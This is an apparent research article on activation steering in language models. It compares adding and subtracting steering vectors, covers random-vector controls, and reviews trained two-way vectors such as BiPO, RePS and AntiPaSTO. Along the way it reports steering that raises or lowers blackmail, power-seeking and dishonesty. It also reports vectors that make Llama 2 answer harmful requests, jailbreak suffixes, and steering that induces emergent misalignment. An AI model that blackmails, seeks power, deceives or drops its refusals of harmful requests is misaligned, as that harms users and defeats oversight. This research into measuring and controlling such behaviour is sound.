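In general, pushing against an activation's existing component rotates the activation further than pushing equally hard along that component. If the component had been −4, adding 8 would have rotated the activation further than subtracting 8. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that adding a vector can never rotate an activation by 180°. In the original example, the limit is 66° for adding and 114° for subtracting, however large the coefficient. Subtracting 4.9 would match the 29° rotation from adding 8. But the activation's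 length and component vary from token to token, so no single pair of coefficients will match the rotations for all tokens.

### Direction and length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether concepts depend on an activation's direction or its length. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only the direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

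Length did affect how well the steered models worked, however. To change direction and length separately, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each activation with

h′ = βr(γu + √(1 − γ²) q).

Here r is the activation's original length, u is the steering vector scaled to unit length, and q is a unit vector along the rest of the activation. The number γ sets the component along u as a share of the length, and β scales the result. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity on Wikipedia passages by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the target concept varied by only about 2.5 percentage points.

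Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. In the example, rotating the activation to γ = 0.7 while keeping its length at 10 would shrink the part perpendicular to the steering direction from 9.2 to 7.1. Multiplying the rotated activation by 1.2 would bring that part back up to 8.6.

This explanation is incomplete, because β makes no difference to a layer that normalises its input. Adding the same layer output rotates a longer activation less, so the benefit may come from the residual stream, which carries the unnormalised activation forward. The evidence that length matters is also mixed. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a vector with a fixed coefficient, as in ordinary steering, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. They tested only positive values of γ, so length might matter differently when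 the vector is subtracted.

### Odd and even parts

We can separate effects that reverse with the coefficient's sign from effects that don't. Let f(α) be any measured response to steering with coefficient α, such as a happiness rating or accuracy on a test. Then define

odd part = (f(α) − f(−α)) / 2

even part = (f(α) + f(−α)) / 2 − f(0).

The response is f(0) plus the odd part plus the even part when the vector is added, and f(0) minus the odd part plus the even part when it is subtracted. A reversed concept should appear in the odd part because one sign raises the score and the other lowers it, while generic damage should appear in the even part because both signs change the score in the same direction. Wieciech and colleagues' results for random directions fit this expectation, since adding and subtracting them disturbed the model's predictions similarly.

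The table shows three invented vectors and their effects on a happiness rating from 0 to 100.

| What the vector does | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses happiness | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Only damages the text | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| Works only when added | 50 | 50 | 80 | 15 | 15 |

The last vector has a nonzero odd part even though subtracting it does nothing, so a nonzero odd part is not enough to show reversal. Subtraction must also lower the score below its unsteered value, and the text must remain coherent.

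Smaller coefficients make the two parts easier to tell apart. If the response is smooth, then for small α it is roughly

f(α) ≈ f(0) + aα + bα²,

where a and b are constants. The odd part is aα and the even part is bα². Halving the coefficient halves the odd part but cuts the even part to a quarter, so generic damage shrinks faster than a reversible effect.

The informal blackmail experiment with the desperate-minus-calm vector in Gemma 3 12B illustrates this with real data. The table breaks down its results in percentage points.

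| Measure | Size of coefficient | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 1 | 33.5 | −20.5 |
| Blackmail | 2 | 0 | −67 |
| Coherent outputs | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Coherent outputs | 2 | −33 | −60 |

With a coefficient of 1, reversing the vector's sign mostly reversed its effect on blackmail, as we would expect if the vector's two ends were desperation and calm. With a coefficient of 2, the effect was the same with both signs because blackmail fell to zero each time. But the two zeros probably have different causes, because the damage depended on the sign. Adding the vector produced mostly nonsense, while most outputs still made sense after subtraction and may simply have been calm.

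### Even parts without damage

Floor and ceiling effects can create an even part in a model that is working normally. Gemma's blackmail rate without steering was 67%, so it could rise by at most 33 points but fall by as much as 67. This asymmetry probably accounts for some of the −20.5.

Unequal rotation can also produce an even part. Suppose a model's happiness rating is exactly 50 + 50c, where c is the component along the happiness vector divided by the activation's length. This concept is perfectly reversible, and steering never damages the model. For the activation in the earlier example, the rating is 70 without steering, about 90 at +8 and 30 at −8. The odd part is 30 and the even part is −10. Choosing coefficients that cause equal rotations would remove the even part.

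Some asymmetries may come from the concept or the text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered descriptions of the sea along a direction from calm to storm. Turning a calm passage stormy was easy, but calming a stormy one was harder. This compares different starting passages, whereas calculating the odd and even parts would require steering the same passages both ways.

### Random vectors of the same length

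Steering with random vectors shows how much adding a vector of a given size changes the output when its direction has no intended meaning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used random directions as a control for a probe. They generated them in a standard way, drawing each number from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1, which makes every direction equally likely.

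A steering control should use many random vectors, each the same length as the steering vector. A researcher adds and subtracts each one at the same layer, on the same tokens and with the same coefficients. If subtracting the happiness vector lowers happiness no more than the random vectors do, we have no reason to attribute the drop to that vector's meaning.

Even this control doesn't make the pushes fully equivalent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation. Pushing an activation of length 10 by 8 along such a vector, with either sign, increases its length to 12.8 and rotates it by about 39°. The steering vector in the example caused rotations of 29° and 47°. To match the 47° rotation, the random vector would need a coefficient of about 10.8 rather than 8.

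Random vectors may also be unusually damaging. Ordinary activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points in directions where activations hardly vary. This may be why the random vectors in the blackmail experiment did more damage than the subtracted emotion vector. If a vector does less damage than a random one, that is therefore weak evidence that it has the intended meaning.

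In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a control that stays closer to real activations. They shuffle the labels on the training examples, then compute a difference of means as usual. The resulting vector comes from real activations but has no systematic connection to the concept. It usually needs rescaling to match the real vector's length, because the means of two randomly chosen groups tend to be close together.

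### Effects on knowledge tests

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally increased with steering strength, but some weak interventions improved the models' performance on unrelated tests, possibly because any slight disturbance helps.

Yang and colleagues added and subtracted directions in the 2-billion-parameter model to test whether any slight disturbance would improve its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If so, the gains should have remained with both signs, but some disappeared when they reversed the direction, and others became losses. They therefore suggest that the added concepts interact with the abilities that MMLU tests.

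The losses are better evidence for this than the gains that disappeared, because trying many methods and coefficients will produce some small gains by chance, and those would probably disappear in any second test. The result also covers only one test and one small model. The experiment calculated MMLU accuracy from the probabilities of the answer options, so the accuracy doesn't show whether the model could still write properly.

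In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that a vector's quality affects how much ability a model loses. They made difference-of-means vectors for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, then added them with a coefficient of +2.

| Pairs of examples used for the vector | Change in MMLU score, Llama 3 8B | Change in MMLU score, Llama 3 70B |
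|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

A vector made from one pair of texts contains many incidental differences between them, which partly average out with more pairs. The differences that remain are still present when we subtract the vector, so a noisy vector could damage the output with either sign. Hao and colleagues report these scores only for adding the vectors, so we can't tell whether the small gains in the 8B model would remain if we subtracted them instead.

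### Perplexity can change without damage

Hao and colleagues also added the vectors to Llama 3 8B with a coefficient of +1 and measured the steered model's perplexity on answers that the unsteered model had given. Perplexity rose for almost every topic, which they interpret as evidence that even weak steering harms the model.

But a steered model can also predict those answers less well because it would now give different, equally sensible ones. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, Hao and colleagues steered with an SAE latent for French and measured the effect on a random sample of texts. The model's predictions improved most on a French text and worsened most on a Dutch one, which shows that perplexity can depend on a vector's meaning. Subtracting the latent might well do the reverse. A rise in perplexity is more convincing evidence of damage if it occurs with both signs and on texts unrelated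 to the concept.

### When broken text counts as success

In their multiple-choice tests, Hao and colleagues used coefficients from −10 to +10, because the models wrote gibberish beyond that range. Adding a vector increased the target behaviour only up to a coefficient of about +2 in the 8B model and +6 in the 70B model. Larger positive coefficients decreased the behaviour, as negative ones did. A decrease at −5 in the 8B model could therefore mean that the behaviour has reversed, or only that the model has begun to break down, as it apparently does at +5.

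Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, show that an automatic score can be badly misleading. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to follow a developer's instructions when these conflicted with the user's. One setting had a success rate of 27.6%, compared with 13.2% for the unsteered model, even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. They therefore calculated the success rate using only intelligible outputs. This works well when most outputs pass the filter, but if only a few do, those few may not be typical.

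A scoring rule can also misclassify fluent text. In one pair of conflicting instructions, one asked for the present tense and the other for the past. The rule counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as evidence of the present tense. With a coefficient of +5, the steered model sometimes wrote in the future tense, which the rule counted as success. For example, when asked how to save money, it replied that the user would not be able to find any practical ways to do so.

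### Where each sign breaks down

Few papers report the damage to the output from adding a vector separately from the damage from subtracting it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, reports results for positive coefficients on Qwen3.5-27B. The steering was meant to produce coherent, harmful answers. At a coefficient of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. At 5, only four were coherent. Coherent, harmful answers can therefore be rare because the steering is too weak or because it makes the output incoherent.

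| Model | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Gibberish beyond 10 | Gibberish beyond 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Severe repetition at 10 | Coherent at 5, in one published example |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% coherent at 1, 7% at 2 | 100% coherent at 1, 73% at 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% coherent at 1, 20% at 3, 1% at 5 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | Some empty outputs from 0.8 (signs combined) | Some empty outputs from 0.8 (signs combined) |

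The coefficients in different rows aren't comparable because the vectors have different lengths. For Qwen3-32B, Heidari and colleagues express the coefficient as a multiple of the average activation length, so 0.8 means the added vector is 80% as long as an average activation. They saw no such breakdown in the three other models they steered. Gemma is the only model in the table with coherence rates for positive and negative coefficients of the same size, and those rates come from a small experiment.

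A coefficient that leaves the output intact for one set of prompts may damage it for another. Yang and colleagues used English examples to make difference-of-means vectors for Gemma-2-2B-it, then added them with the same coefficient while the model answered prompts in five languages. The vectors raised the target concept's score by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and on average in the other languages. But fluency, scored on the same scale, fell by 0.26 points in English and by 0.58 in the others.

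## Can a vector be trained so that both signs work?

Training can produce a vector that increases a behaviour when added and reduces it when subtracted. Sometimes subtracting it produces the opposite behaviour, not just less of the original. Researchers adjust the vector until it changes the probabilities of example replies as intended, rather than computing it from activations, and they usually keep the model's weights fixed. A vector that works with both signs shows that one axis can control both ends of a behaviour, but not that the model uses this axis for both when it processes ordinary text.

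### Bi-directional preference optimisation

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) because difference-of-means vectors often failed to control what a model wrote. In one example, they asked Llama 2 7B whether to keep quiet about a find of buried gold, filled in the answer "claim the wealth", added a wealth-seeking vector and let the model continue. It advised against claiming the gold. Evidently, the activations at a filled-in answer can be a poor guide to what the model will write.

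BiPO trains on questions that each come with two full replies, one showing the target behaviour (T) and one showing its opposite (O). The effect of adding a vector w to the activations at one layer is

F(w) = log [P_w(T) / P(T)] − log [P_w(O) / P(O)],

where P is a reply's probability without steering and P_w is its probability with w added. The first term is positive if w makes the target reply more likely. The second subtracts the same measure for the opposite reply. The loss for the trained vector v is

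−log σ(dβF(dv)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1, that sets how far the probabilities can shift before the loss levels off. At each step, the algorithm sets d to +1 or −1 at random. The loss falls when adding v favours the target reply, if d is +1, or when subtracting v favours the opposite reply, if d is −1.

The table compares two invented vectors. The first works with both signs, and the second works only when added.

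| F(v) | F(−v) | Loss, d = +1 | Loss, d = −1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Training with d = +1 alone would favour the second vector, while training with both signs favours the first. Both vectors have an odd part of 20, but the second also has an even part of 20, which BiPO penalises. If adding and subtracting a vector always had equal and opposite effects, the two halves of the loss would be identical and only one half would be needed.

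### Rejecting power

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 score Llama 2's open-ended answers from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, 1 meant that the model clearly rejected the power on offer, 2 was neutral, and 4 meant that it would pursue the power regardless of ethical risks. This scale distinguishes the opposite of a trait from its absence, unlike a score that only measures how much of the trait is left.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
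|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless and honest | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

Subtracting the power-seeking vector moved the average most of the way to outright rejection. When asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the unsteered model said it wouldn't aspire to the role. With a coefficient of −2, the model argued that wanting to be president is a bad idea, and with +2 it said it would definitely want the job. However, the unsteered average was already below neutral, so subtraction strengthened an existing reluctance.

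Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because adding or subtracting four such vectors changed Llama 2's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most half a percentage point.

Llama 2 answered none of the plain harmful requests without steering. When they added a vector trained to favour helpful answers over refusals, the model answered 73%. Subtraction couldn't lower a score of zero, so they tested it on harmful requests with a suffix designed to defeat the model's safety training. These succeeded 16% of the time without steering and never after subtraction. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so this result doesn't show that the model still answered harmless requests after subtraction.

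The experiments don't isolate the effect of training with both signs. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned extra weights with ordinary preference training, which pushes only towards the target, and couldn't get similar two-way control by reversing those weights. But that method also differs from BiPO in other ways.

### Reference-free Preference Steering

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed both the loss and the meaning of its negative half. Its method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses an ordinary reply y and a reply c that includes a chosen concept. For example, if the instruction asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling, y is a plain list, while c describes the houses in terms of slot machines and roulette. This comparison is unipolar, because y leaves out gambling without expressing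 its opposite.

For the positive sign, RePS computes

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |c|) log P₊(c) − (1 / |y|) log P₊(y).

P₊ is a reply's probability with the vector added at a randomly chosen positive strength. Dividing by the number of tokens, |c| or |y|, keeps a reply's length from dominating its score. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log P(y) − log P(c), computed with the unsteered model, so concept replies that the model would rarely write get more weight. Δ⁺ rises as adding the vector makes c more likely relative to y.

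For the negative sign, the replies swap places:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻ / |y|) log P₋(y) − (1 / |c|) log P₋(c).

The weight β⁻ follows the same rule with the replies swapped, and it usually equals 1 because the model is already more likely to produce y. The complete loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

P₋ is not the probability after subtracting the vector. For steering vectors, Wu and colleagues compute it after a one-sided ablation,

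h′ = h − max(h·w, 0) w / |w|²,

which removes an activation's component along the vector w if it is positive and otherwise does nothing. The negative half of RePS therefore trains the vector so that removing it gives the ordinary reply, which is absence. Training never pushes an activation past zero.

RePS also drops BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model's probabilities. Wu and colleagues argue that this comparison keeps the steered model too close to its original behaviour, which is unhelpful when the goal is to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering a programming question.

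### Steering and suppression on AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores each reply from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so incoherent text scores low even if it expresses the concept. To test suppression, they used prompts rewritten to call for the concept and applied the trained vector with negative coefficients, although training had used one-sided ablation.

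To score suppression, they replaced the concept score s with 2 − s, which rewards the concept's absence. If the concept is gambling, a reply that doesn't mention it gets full marks on this part, whatever else it discusses. If the concept is positive sentiment, a neutral reply and a miserable one get the same score.

The "plain training" columns show results for vectors trained only to make the concept replies more likely, without any negative half. Higher scores are better throughout.

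| Model and layer | Steering: prompt | Steering: RePS | Steering: plain training | Suppression: prompt | Suppression: RePS | Suppression: plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
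| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

RePS steered better than plain training in every comparison, but prompting usually worked better than RePS. On the Gemma 2 models, steering scores were only 0.16 to 0.32 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.17 to 0.22 for BiPO vectors.

Subtracting a vector can remove a concept even without training the negative side. Vectors trained without a negative half suppressed concepts as well as RePS vectors in the smaller models and only somewhat worse in the larger ones. The two kinds of vectors also had high cosine similarities for the same concept. One likely reason is that the negative half changes the vector little, because the unsteered model already prefers the ordinary reply. Wu and colleagues did reject a version of RePS without the negative half, but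 they compared versions on only three concepts and don't report how much worse it was.

The trained vectors had a clearer advantage when users told the model to ignore its instructions. On 20 rules about style and format, such as using emojis, RePS scored 0.73 for suppression in Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 0.28 for a prompt forbidding the behaviour. In the 12B model, subtracting the vector worked well for a specific language, emojis and exclamation marks, but less well for the past tense and the passive voice. Having an opposite isn't what makes a concept easy to suppress, since the passive voice has an obvious opposite and a language has none. Wu and colleagues suggest that replies in an unexpected language or full of emojis differ more from the model's usual output and so give training a stronger signal.

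BiPO's low scores on AxBench don't refute its results on power-seeking, because AxBench tests for unrelated concepts in ordinary answers and its training pairs contain no opposite replies. Researchers still use BiPO where opposites are available. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trained vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on replies that seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Other successors to BiPO train for only one direction. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) learns a positive strength for each tutor along a shared vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses only the positive half of its preference loss. According to the paper, two-way steering would require training separate strengths for promoting and suppressing a concept.

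### Two signs from two words

BiPO and RePS both need example replies that show which behaviour to favour. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tried to train without them, using 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in the word "honest" or "dishonest", as in "You are honest… What is the capital of France?" The method records the activations for both prompts in a pair before the model answers and takes their difference, r.

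Strictly speaking, AntiPaSTO doesn't train a vector. It trains an adapter, a set of adjustments to the model's weight matrices, with a setting α of −1, 0 or +1. The settings −1 and +1 rotate each matrix's input directions in opposite ways. If δ₊ and δ₋ are the changes in r at the two settings, the main part of the loss rewards a negative value of

cos(δ₊, r) × cos(δ₋, r).

The product is negative when one setting widens the gap between the honest and dishonest prompts and the other narrows it. An ordinary steering vector would shift both activations equally, so the gap at that layer wouldn't change. A second term penalises large changes in the next-token probabilities, and a third penalises preferences that fail to move in opposite directions. The loss doesn't determine which setting means "honest", so Clark uses a small validation set to find out.

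Clark tested the adapter on moral dilemmas where honesty conflicts with other values, and on control questions about arithmetic and favourite colours. In Gemma 3 1B, it changed 30% of the answers about honesty, compared with 10% for simple prompts, and only 2% changed in the wrong direction. But it also changed 47% of the answers to the control questions. The next table gives average scores for OLMo 3 7B Think, measured as log-odds in favour of the labelled answer.

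| Questions | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The two settings have opposite effects on average, but the effects are not specific to honesty, because the control scores move at least as far. An individual answer can also behave differently from the average. In an example about telling a white lie to keep a job, the score in favour of lying was 0.63 without steering, 1.13 with the adapter set towards honesty and 1.00 with it set towards dishonesty. Both settings raised the score, although Clark presents the change as smooth and monotonic.

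### Training that found only one direction

Most of the alternatives Clark tried failed. Difference-of-means vectors had almost no effect on the dilemmas. When standard preference losses were applied to activations, they pushed in only one direction and made the output collapse. Several versions of LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with few extra weights, either learned nothing or lowered the loss without producing useful steering. During development, training repeatedly yielded dimensions that worked for honesty or dishonesty, but not both.

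Even the final method's results depend heavily on its random starting point. The best runs on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B beat prompting, but runs from most starting points failed on these larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the best run scored less than half as well as prompting on Clark's combined measure.

When steering did work, the output often deteriorated sooner in one direction than the other. Across 500 runs, only 8% of questions were consistently easier to steer in the same direction regardless of the starting point. Most of this asymmetry therefore came from training the vector rather than from a stable bias in the model. Qwen3 was an exception, as it was on average easier to steer towards dishonesty. A trained axis that works in only one direction is weak evidence that the model lacks a two-way axis, because another training run might find one.

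### Finding a two-way axis or making one

BiPO left the model's weights fixed, so the model's later layers could already turn v into one behaviour and −v into the other. The vectors also worked on new questions, and those trained on Llama 2 still steered two related fine-tuned models, so they didn't depend only on peculiarities of the training examples.

But the later layers may never receive activations that vary along v in ordinary text. Suppose love and hate are separate features, as ojorgensen suggested, and a model stores each as its own number. A loving letter is (3, 0), a hateful one is (0, 3), a tax form is (0, 0) and a letter from someone torn between love and hate is (3, 3). BiPO could combine the two features into one control, v = (1, −1), which adds love and removes hate, and both signs would work. But the tax form and the torn letter both have a component of zero along v, although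 the model represents them differently.

A better test would train one vector only to promote love and another only to promote hate. Neither loss would force the vectors to point in opposite directions, so it would be evidence of a real opposition if they nearly did. Researchers would still need to check that ordinary loving, neutral and hateful texts lie in that order along the line.

AntiPaSTO is weaker evidence about the untrained model because it changes the weights that process the activations. If a vector works both ways without training, optimisation can't be the reason. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues got this result for sentiment with a bipolar difference of means, and *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* improved two-way control just by flipping the signs of some attention heads' vectors. But the choice of examples can still combine separate features. In the example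 above, subtracting the mean of the hateful texts from the mean of the loving ones also gives a multiple of (1, −1).
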